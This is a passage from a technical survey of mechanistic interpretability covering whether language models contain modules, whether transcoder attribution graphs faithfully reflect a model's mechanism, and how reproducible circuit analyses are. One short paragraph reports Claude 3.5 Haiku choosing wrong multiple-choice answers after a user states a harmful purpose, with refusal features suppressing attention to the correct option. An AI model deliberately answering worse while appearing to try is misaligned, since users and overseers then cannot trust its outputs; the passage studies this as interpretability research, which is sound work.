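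Using learned features instead of neurons doesn't solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits had an average reuse of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neuron circuits, and most of the difference came from addition. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and about a tenth of the size.

Li and Subramani didn't test sufficiency, and they point out that larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

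### Neurons shared by related tasks

Larger models show clear divisions between groups of tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used 46 tasks from four areas that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people.

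Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. On average, the neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% if the tasks came from the same area and 3.0% if they didn't. A standard clustering algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four areas.

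To test the effect on behaviour, Han and colleagues took the neurons they had found for one task and replaced their activity on another task with the values from the other problem in the pair. This lowered accuracy by 25.9% within an area and 2.5% across areas:

| Area of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same area | Loss on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
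| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Tasks in the same area share vocabulary, so the neurons might be responding to words about people or objects rather than to reasoning. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

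This is strong evidence for specificity at the level of whole areas. It is weaker evidence for consistency, because Han and colleagues measured overlap between tasks, not between examples of one task. Even within an area, most of the important neurons differed from task to task. Their results are therefore fairly compatible with those of Li and Subramani. Related tasks share some neurons and unrelated tasks share very few, but the important neurons may still vary a great deal between examples of the same task.

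### Heads that serve one ability

Attention heads look more specific when researchers study them without the MLP blocks. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the few heads whose removal most damages an ability such as solving maths problems or writing code.

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so testing them one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations of the model. Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, takes far fewer if only a handful of heads matter. The researchers switch off a random subset of heads, measure the model's accuracy, and repeat this with other subsets. They then solve for the effect of each head:

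x̂ = the x that minimises (1/2M) · ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ · Σⱼ |xⱼ|

M is the number of evaluations, and y is the list of accuracies. Each row of Φ records which heads were off in one evaluation, and β₀ is the accuracy with every head on. xⱼ is the change in accuracy caused by removing head j. The last term pushes most of the xⱼ to zero, which makes it possible to solve for 1,024 unknowns with 100 or 200 evaluations. The method assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up, so it could miss heads that can replace each other.

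On a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, removing the top five heads lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 41 percentage points and that of Qwen 2.5 7B by 60. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by about one point in both models. Removing the same five Llama heads lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic dataset by 60 points. The results for code were more uneven, with losses of 7 to 49 points depending on the model.

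These heads are necessary and fairly specific, but they aren't sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the task's heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. Part of the specificity comes from filtering. Several models have heads that many tasks need, which the researchers call universal heads and excluded from the results before looking for heads that serve one ability. Switching off one universal head in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on maths, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks.

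That filtering makes the results easier to reconcile with the lack of specificity that Li and Subramani found. A full circuit for maths would include universal heads and MLP blocks, so ablating it would damage almost everything. The five heads are the part that remains after excluding the shared parts. Both studies found such a part for arithmetic, but Li and Subramani mostly failed to find one for their other tasks.

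Whether a head looks specific also depends on which other tasks researchers test. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, one or two heads seemed important for questions about hazardous biology. The same heads also mattered for hazardous chemistry and cybersecurity, and for a broad exam with a similar multiple-choice format. Removing one of them reduced the model to guessing on all of these. Bair and colleagues therefore describe them as heads for multiple-choice questions that test knowledge. If the researchers had compared biology only with story completion, they would probably have concluded that the model has a biology head.

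### Looking for modules without a list of tasks

All of these studies start with tasks that people chose, but a model may not divide its work the same way. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from ordinary text instead. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and maths texts, and looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly become important together.

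On each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token:

score(j) = |h_j · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h_j|

Here h_j is the neuron's activity, and p(ŷ) is the probability that the model gives to its top prediction. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They built a graph that links two neurons if they appeared on the list together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The Leiden algorithm divided the graph into communities, which are groups with many links inside them. The number of communities depends on a resolution setting, so the researchers used six settings and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which came up on more than a fifth of all prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

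A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers. All three use the KL divergence, which measures how much an intervention changes the model's predictions for the next token. It is zero if the predictions don't change.

1. Ablating the community's neurons in those layers must change the predictions a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7).
2. Ablating all the other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, must change them very little (at most 0.2).
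3. Ablating the community along with those other neurons must again change the predictions a lot (at least 0.7).

The third test is needed because some layers contribute almost nothing on a given prompt, and any group of neurons in such a layer would pass the second test.

One community has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. After "an", it promotes words that begin with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential". Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial", which would be ungrammatical. The community passed the tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an".

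The researchers took 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the test on them. Removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six and four always-on neurons, while removing the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers, produced a median divergence of 0.053. Removing a single member of the community makes almost no difference because the others compensate, so the community is necessary only as a group.

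This is about as close to a module as anything in the literature, but its sufficiency is limited because the other 26 layers kept all their MLP neurons and every attention head stayed active. Shilov and colleagues also tested communities only on prompts where at least one member had a high score, so they didn't directly measure how much removing the six neurons would harm the model's performance on unrelated text.

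At least one community passed the test on 10.3% of nearly nine million held-out prompts. Requiring the same community to account for at least four layers lowers this to 8.7%, and requiring at least twelve lowers it to 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons still account for at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

A prompt could pass the tests by luck, because there are thousands of communities and the researchers tried many sets of layers for each. To estimate how often this happens, they did a separate run with a million prompts in which they shuffled the neurons between communities, keeping the number from each layer the same. The shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. So most of the coverage is not due to luck, but about nine in ten prompts have no layer that a known community explains.

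Most of the communities also have fairly simple functions. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function and found that 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", 20% adjusted the probability of particular words, often by suppressing one, and only 4% involved retrieval or computation. Grammar accounted for 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts that the communities explain, because a few grammatical choices come up constantly.

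If the model had many more modules, the method would still miss many of them. It analyzes only the last token, so it can't find groups of neurons that work across several positions. It also assigns every neuron to a single community at each resolution, although a neuron might belong to several. The true coverage could therefore be higher than the 10.3% this search found.

### Addition as a shared part

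Reuse across tasks is clearest in arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph has parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 into a rough total in the low nineties. Another computes the last digit, combining a feature for numbers ending in 6 with one for numbers ending in 9 to activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

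The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, it helps the model predict the year in a citation, which can depend on adding the volume number to the year the journal started. If researchers had looked separately for a citation circuit and an addition circuit, they would have found this feature in both.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found the same kind of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B and traced it to individual neurons (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026). They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. The model adds the numbers first and then converts the result. August is month 8, so it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. Earlier research had shown that the model represents the months in a circle, so it could have moved six steps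 around that circle instead.

To show this, the researchers trained a method to find small subspaces of the residual stream that carry the answer. These had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums. The researchers then copied their contents from one prompt to another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. In this second experiment, the model gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never answered with a month.

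Even when the model had answered a question about months incorrectly, copying the activity from that question led the model to output the right total in 63% of interventions. So the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, which suggests that conversion is a separate step.

The addition takes place in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons whose output vectors lie mostly enough within the answer subspace:

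ω = ‖R · d‖ ÷ ‖d‖ > 0.4

Here d is the neuron's output vector, and R projects it onto the subspace. For sums, 28 neurons passed, or 0.2% of the layer. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the remainder when the total is divided by its period. For a total of 14, the remainders for the first four periods are:

| Period | Remainder of 14 |
|---|---|
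| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 |

Each group writes its remainder into the residual stream as an angle on a circle, and no single neuron holds the answer. The short periods help the model tell neighbouring numbers apart. When the researchers ablated the two neurons with period 2, which track whether the total is odd or even, the model became more likely to be off by one.

The four tasks use largely the same neurons. The selection rule picks out 28 neurons for sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Except for one neuron in the hours set, the neurons for hours, months and weekdays all belong to the set for sums. Months and weekdays may need fewer neurons because their totals are small. Measuring each task separately and adding up the counts would give 85 neurons, about three times the number the model uses.

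Ablating the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in layer 18 lowered it only to 86%. The 28 are therefore necessary, and sufficient within their layer. But most of the errors after the second ablation involved two large numbers, so the selection rule probably missed some neurons with long periods.

Two of the heads that Bair and colleagues found using compressed sensing account for most of the damage to maths in the same model. Earlier research had shown that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. They are in layers 15 and 16, just before the neurons that add. The heads and neurons may be two stages of one module, but neither study tested them together.

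Even here, the boundary of the module is uncertain. The search by Shilov and colleagues also found a community for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, but it has eight neurons, in layers 18 and 19. Many of the 28 neurons for sums still scored highly in that search. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of them, along with 14 of the 15 neurons for weekdays. The two methods locate addition in roughly the same part of the model but give the circuit different boundaries.

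### Whether a shared part keeps its role

Finding the same unit in two circuits doesn't prove that it does the same thing in both. Li and Subramani cite an earlier finding that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, the two-person task and one about coloured objects, share 78% of the heads in their circuits. Units that every task needs would also produce such overlaps, which researchers had taken as evidence of a shared algorithm.

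In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested directly whether heads keep their role. Each prompt lists three facts about a small network, such as whether A connects to B, and asks the model to report either Fact 1 or Fact 2. Without changing the prompt, they added a vector to the residual stream in an early layer, which made the model behave as if it had been asked for the other fact.

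In both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, the edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts lead to different answers. It also changed what later heads responded to. Before the edit, one head responded almost entirely to Fact 1. The edit raised the share of its response that depended on Fact 2 by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen.

A head's effect on later layers can also change. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the researchers first asked whether a path runs from A through B to C, then kept the facts fixed and asked whether A connects to C directly. One head's effect on a later head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, while its effect further along the residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

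Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that a component's role depends on the task. That is true if "reading Fact 1" counts as a role. But we could also say that the head's role is always to pass on whichever fact the question is about, and that only its input changes. The shared head in Llama 3.2 3B that attends to digits, truth values or names can be described the same way. The changes in influence are harder to explain this way, because both the head's input and its effect on later parts of the model changed.

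The distinction matters less for measuring resources than for deciding whether two tasks share a module or only use the same head, because the head takes up the same space either way. Restoring a single head to its state before the edit undid less than 2% of the change in the model's answer, so most of that change must have depended on other parts of the model.

A module in one model may also be missing from another that does the same task. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu grouped heads by what they attend to and ablated each group. On the task with two people, removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, removing the corresponding heads raised accuracy by 6 and 26 points, respectively.

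A head's attention pattern is also an unreliable guide to its function. In Pythia, removing the top five heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points, even though those heads look like the source of the answer. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main group of heads with a similar effect. Researchers therefore have to test for a module again in each new model.

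### Parts of the model or products of the chosen unit

No candidate has passed all four tests in full:

| Candidate | Necessary | Sufficient | Consistent | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits of heads and blocks (Li and Subramani) | On most tasks | Not tested | Yes | Hardly |
| Circuits of neurons (Li and Subramani) | On most tasks | Not tested | No | Yes |
| Five maths heads (Bair and colleagues) | Yes | No | Across two datasets | Yes, after filtering |
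| Six "an" neurons (Shilov and colleagues) | Yes | Within six layers | Yes | Probably |
| 28 addition neurons (Feucht and colleagues) | Yes | Within one layer | Across four tasks | Not tested outside arithmetic |

A sceptic could argue that modules are products of the unit researchers choose. Li and Subramani used the same models, tasks and examples throughout, and their circuits changed from consistent to specific when they switched from blocks to neurons. Circuits have to overlap when there are only a few large units to choose from, while small units offer so many near-equivalent choices that the same ones seldom come up twice. The communities also depend on the resolution setting. The best single resolution explains 5.7% of prompts, and pooling all six raises this to 10.3%.

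However, some of the evidence doesn't depend on the choice of unit. When Feucht and colleagues copied a total from a sum into a question about months, they used a subspace of the residual stream, which isn't made of heads or neurons. If the two tasks only appeared to share a mechanism because of how researchers had divided up the model, there would be no reason to expect the copied total to make the model answer "February". The neurons that write to this subspace were also necessary, and a separate search that used no information about arithmetic found an addition group in the same part of the model. The "an" neurons also worked on thousands of prompts that weren't used to find them, and shuffled communities did much worse than real ones.

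The evidence favors the view that modules are real but cover only part of what a model does. The convincing cases are narrow operations, such as adding two numbers or choosing a word after "an". There is little sign of a module for answering science questions, and perhaps we shouldn't expect one, because the task combines reading, recall and multiple choice, which the model also needs for other tasks.

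The 28 addition neurons would fail a specificity test if researchers treated months and weekdays as separate tasks, since ablating the neurons harms both, but they could pass if the task were addition. A low specificity score may therefore mean that a circuit has no clear function, or that its function is narrower than the task and several tasks use it. To tell which, researchers have to test the circuit on tasks that share the suspected operation and on tasks that don't.

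## Whether the trace describes the model's own mechanism

The addition neurons and the "an" neurons are parts of the original model. An attribution graph consists mostly of transcoder features, which belong to a second model that researchers trained to imitate the original. If the second model reaches the same output in a different way, the graph shows a mechanism that the original doesn't have, and a module found in the graph may not exist in the original.

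### The same output by different steps

Two programs can sort a list with different algorithms and produce the same output, so the output doesn't show which algorithm each one used. Olah (2025) uses this comparison in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* to explain why an accurate transcoder can still be misleading. A trace is mechanistically faithful to the degree that it describes the steps the original model takes, not only its output.

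There is a limit to how far a transcoder can stray, because it has to reproduce the MLP outputs at every layer. If a sorting program had to match another program's memory after every step, it would probably have to use the same algorithm. But a transcoder can still differ from the model within a single layer, as Olah showed with a very small example. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

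yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, but one particular list, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned the right features for single numbers. It also learned a feature that recognises p and outputs p as a whole:

contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ · (p · x) − b)

The original model does nothing special with p. The transcoder memorised it because the sparsity penalty makes one active feature cheaper than three.

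For example, suppose λ = 1, b = 2, and only this feature is active near p. On p, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is correct. If the first number in the list drops to 0.9, only the first output of the original drops. In the transcoder, the feature's activation drops to 0.9, so the first three outputs all drop. A trace through this feature would wrongly show that the second output depends on the first input.

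Olah then penalised the transcoder for responding differently from the original to small changes in the input. The memorised feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly inaccurate. Olah calls the work very preliminary and does not expect a real transcoder to match a real model's responses perfectly, because superposition would blur those responses.

The conditions for this kind of error are common, because ordinary training text also contains passages that recur many times, such as software licences, and researchers train transcoders to be sparse. An attribution graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model, even when its output is exactly right.

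### How well the replacement fits

The strictest test of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is to run the model with the CLT in place of every MLP and no error corrections. In this test, the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model matched the original model's top prediction only about half the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives that figure.

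The normalised reconstruction error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5% for that CLT and 21.7% for the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best-known case studies, such as the one about Dallas and Austin, are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the fit is poorer.

Full replacement is a harsh test, because errors build up. In the local replacement model, the output always matches, and what varies is how much of the explanation consists of errors. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores:

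- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that we can follow all the way back to the tokens of the prompt.

Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which raises a logit. Suppose also that 20% of the input at each of these three steps comes from an error node. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, because some of the influence is lost to errors at every step. Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even if each step is explained equally well.

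Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for dictionaries of 10 million features:

| Features | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two kinds of transcoder explain single steps about equally well. Applying the same arithmetic to the average paths gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for per-layer transcoders, close to the reported replacement scores. The calculation is rough because real paths vary in length and in how much error enters at each step, but it suggests that most of the CLT's advantage comes from its shorter paths. That advantage is real if the original model also takes those shorter paths, but the CLT would also score higher if it left out steps that the model performs.

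Neither score can distinguish these cases, because both count an active feature as part of the explanation whether or not the original model uses anything like it. Distinguishing them requires changing something inside the original model.

### What interventions confirm

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence of one feature on another in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

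Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because direct effects within the patched layers must match the graph. The comparison also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative.

A broader test made the same change at a single token position in both the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects at each later layer. One layer on, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but their normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The gap then widened from layer to layer. The direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation denominators, which in a normal run adjust to the size of the residual stream.

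Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately and their features are easier to interpret. So a more accurate CLT isn't necessarily more faithful. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results on direction.

The many successful interventions in the case studies are compatible with these results because they test much coarser claims. Researchers change a whole supernode and check whether other supernodes become more or less active. In the graph for 36 + 59, for example, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path and left the path for the approximate total mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have led to 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment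 supports the division into two paths, but the graph doesn't predict the exact answers.

Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons an intervention can contradict a graph. A direct effect may be real but too weak to matter beside mechanisms the graph missed, or an indirect effect, which passes through other features, may not exist in the original model. They consider changes in the model's output the best evidence, because freezing quantities can't guarantee such changes. By this standard, the swap that made the model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" is much stronger evidence than a drop in the activation of a neighbouring feature.

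### Why a head attends where it does

Some parts of the mechanism are missing from the graph altogether, such as why the model attended to "Sally" in the Aunt Sally prompt.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku correctly chose B. The attribution graph traced this choice to the letter B beside 1945, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless.

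Kamath and colleagues developed a repair in July 2025. It starts from the attention score, xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ, which depends on the residual streams at the two positions. If each stream is roughly a sum of features, with activations a and directions v, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ(i) · aₙ(j) · (vₘᵀ · W_QK · vₙ) + terms for constants and errors

A large term means that feature m at the receiving position and feature n at the other position together attract the head's attention. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 such terms, so researchers rank them and read the largest.

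Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is hard to calculate with transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and tracing only from one layer to the next, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. But this makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear again, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

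On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what 3 to 10% of the model's heads could match at the "Sally" position. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. The researchers probably had to change so many heads because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

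On the question about the war, the heads attend to "correct answer" features, especially when other features indicate that the model should give a multiple-choice answer. Moving the "correct answer" features from 1945 to another option shifted the model's choice as expected. The features for "1945" and "end of World War 2" seem to produce the "correct answer" features, but error nodes obscure how.

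The researchers also used the method to find a mechanism they had not predicted. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond to a match between "banana" and the stated colour, and others to a mismatch. The model could instead have recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

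Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), a set of preliminary notes, applied the same approach to a case where Haiku often picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question after the user announces a harmful purpose. The model still seems to represent the right answer, but features related to refusal and harm reduce the attention that answer receives. A graph with frozen attention would not have shown this, because the change is in where the heads attend.

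These traces explain attention scores, but a token's score alone does not determine how much a head attends to it. The softmax weighs each score against the scores at other positions, so a head may attend to one token because every other token scored badly. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those other scores, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Later work takes other approaches to the problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents a way to split the space in which heads compare positions into a few interpretable parts, including parts for categories of meaning. HeadVis, a visualisation tool that the Transformer Circuits Thread published in 2026, helps researchers check what a head does across many kinds of text, which can differ a lot from what it does on one dataset.

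### Errors and silent features

Error nodes cause a different kind of gap. They feed into other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In most published examples, features make up enough of the graph for researchers to find something of interest.

But in one case the errors hid how the model recognised a harmful request. Someone asked for software to steal passwords, scrambling the spelling to disguise the request, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised, since the CLT had seen little text like this in training. Still, unusual inputs are often the ones that researchers most want to understand.

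A graph can also be incomplete because it includes only active features, and sometimes the important fact is that a feature is inactive. For example, when Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, the suppressed "can't answer" features don't appear in the graph by default.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but they have to know which one. In the largest CLT for Haiku, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the prompt about Jordan with one about the unknown Michael Batkin and looking at every feature active on either prompt. They also suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were ablated. Methods that start from a pair of prompts, such as attribution patching, have less of this problem because they score a unit by how much its activation differs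 between the two prompts.

### Steps that cross-layer features skip

The shorter paths in CLT graphs raise the question of whether they are faithful to the model's own mechanism. For example, an interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features appears in the per-layer graph but not in the CLT graph.

Some of the repetition in per-layer graphs may reflect computation that the model itself repeats. In many models, including the 18-layer one, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so an old contribution fades unless later layers add to it. If several MLPs keep "Copenhagen" readable in this way, one CLT feature can stand in for all of them. Ameisen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a single missing feature in a long chain would otherwise cut off the trace. But they say the CLT is unfaithful if the original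 model does have the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, describes a small model in which we know the right answer. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the first layer computes

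e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Either e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if a and b are equal. In the same way, g and h depend on c and d. The sum is therefore 2 when both pairs differ, and i is 1 only in that case. The second layer can't compute i without the first layer's results.

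A CLT trained on this model reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any features at the second layer. Eight features at the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. A trace would therefore show the inputs leading straight to the answer. But the original model can no longer produce the answer if the connection between its two layers is cut. Per-layer transcoders found the correct two steps.

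The sparsity penalty encourages this mistake because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Suppose every decoder vector has length 1 and every active feature has an activation of 1. Two features that each write to one layer have a total length of 1 + 1 = 2, while one feature that writes to both layers has a length of √2, or about 1.41. The tanh in the penalty widens the gap, because once it levels off, the penalty is twice as large for two active features as for one. So if a shallow circuit reconstructs the outputs equally well, training favours it over the correct one.

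This model has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn. No transcoder could list all the sentences in a language, but transcoders trained on real models show signs of a similar tendency. In GPT-2 small, a CLT had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at many later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers in CLT graphs, but from all depths in per-layer graphs.

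The two methods can also lead to different accounts of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT licence, a standard software licence, with "sell". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for words like "sell" and "sale". In the CLT graph, features for individual tokens lead almost directly to the output, which looks like pure memorisation. When the researchers suppressed the general verb features, the model switched to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

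This suggests that the verb features play a real part in the model's computation and that the CLT missed them. It isn't proof, because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the per-layer transcoders could have introduced steps of their own. Olah's example with absolute values involved only one layer, so restricting each feature to a single layer doesn't guarantee faithfulness. One proposed fix is to penalize each feature separately for every layer it writes to, so that one feature writing to several layers is no longer penalized less than several features writing to one layer each.

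### A check against a known circuit

Researchers can also test the method on a behavior for which they have already worked out much of the mechanism by other means. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it, whatever the starting year is. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) revisited this circuit with per-layer transcoders and reported new details.

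Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried to recover the known mechanism using a CLT with about 590,000 features and a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers traced the sentence about 1711, picked the most influential features, and varied the starting year to see what each feature does.

They found relevant features, but these don't work like the known neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promotes years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Other features are too narrow, such as one that affects the prediction only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and another only when it is 11. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, which is the wrong direction for the task.

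One feature promotes even numbers after odd ones. It also fires before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent a general idea of opposites. The 2023 study reported nothing similar.

The recovery is therefore partial. The features that respond to a single year look like entries in a lookup table, as we would expect if sparsity pressure had split a general comparison into special cases. But there are other explanations. Goodfire chose the features with one prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many, and more prompts might have removed some of the odd ones. The analysis also measured each feature's effect on the output in isolation, so it could have missed a proper comparison that several broad or narrow features make together.

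According to Neuronpedia, other groups have rebuilt the attribution-graph method and reproduced many of the original findings, so programming mistakes are unlikely to explain them. The replications are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the new versions also depend on transcoders and would share their biases.

### How often a trace is informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, though they found this difficult to quantify precisely. They add that even their published successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, they found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes, or the CLT has no features for some of the planned words.

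The estimate of a quarter measures how often researchers learned something from a graph, not how often the graph was correct. A graph can be clear but wrong, as in the Boolean model, where the false circuit is simpler than the true one. An accurate graph can also be confusing, because the original mechanism may be complicated.

Arora and colleagues avoid some of these problems by tracing with MLP neurons. Because they don't use a substitute model, their traces can't contain features that memorise a passage the original model processes like any other, or that skip a step the original model performs.

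The connections between neurons are still estimates. Relevance patching also freezes attention, so it doesn't show why a head attended where it did, and its scores may not predict the effect of a large change. A neuron trace therefore also needs intervention tests. Because the trace doesn't use a substitute model that could compute something else, a failed test means that the estimated effects or the labels are wrong.

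## Whether a second analysis would find the same circuit

Intervention tests show whether a traced circuit affects the model as the trace implies, but not whether a second researcher using another method or another sample of prompts would trace the same circuit. Two analyses can also agree and both be wrong, because errors can be repeatable. If the sparsity penalty leads a cross-layer transcoder to skip a step, the transcoder may well skip that step every time.

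In the most direct comparison, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to the same examples in the same five models. The two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 when the units were heads and blocks, and by 0.16 when they were neurons. EAP-IG's circuits of heads and blocks for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

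The overlap here is the Jaccard index:

overlap = units in both circuits ÷ units in at least one of them

If one analysis finds heads A, B, C and D, and another finds C, D, E and F, they share two of the six heads found in total. The overlap is therefore 0.33, even though half of each circuit is in the other. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.16 means that 28% of each circuit's units are in the other, 0.23 means 37%, and 0.56 means 72%.

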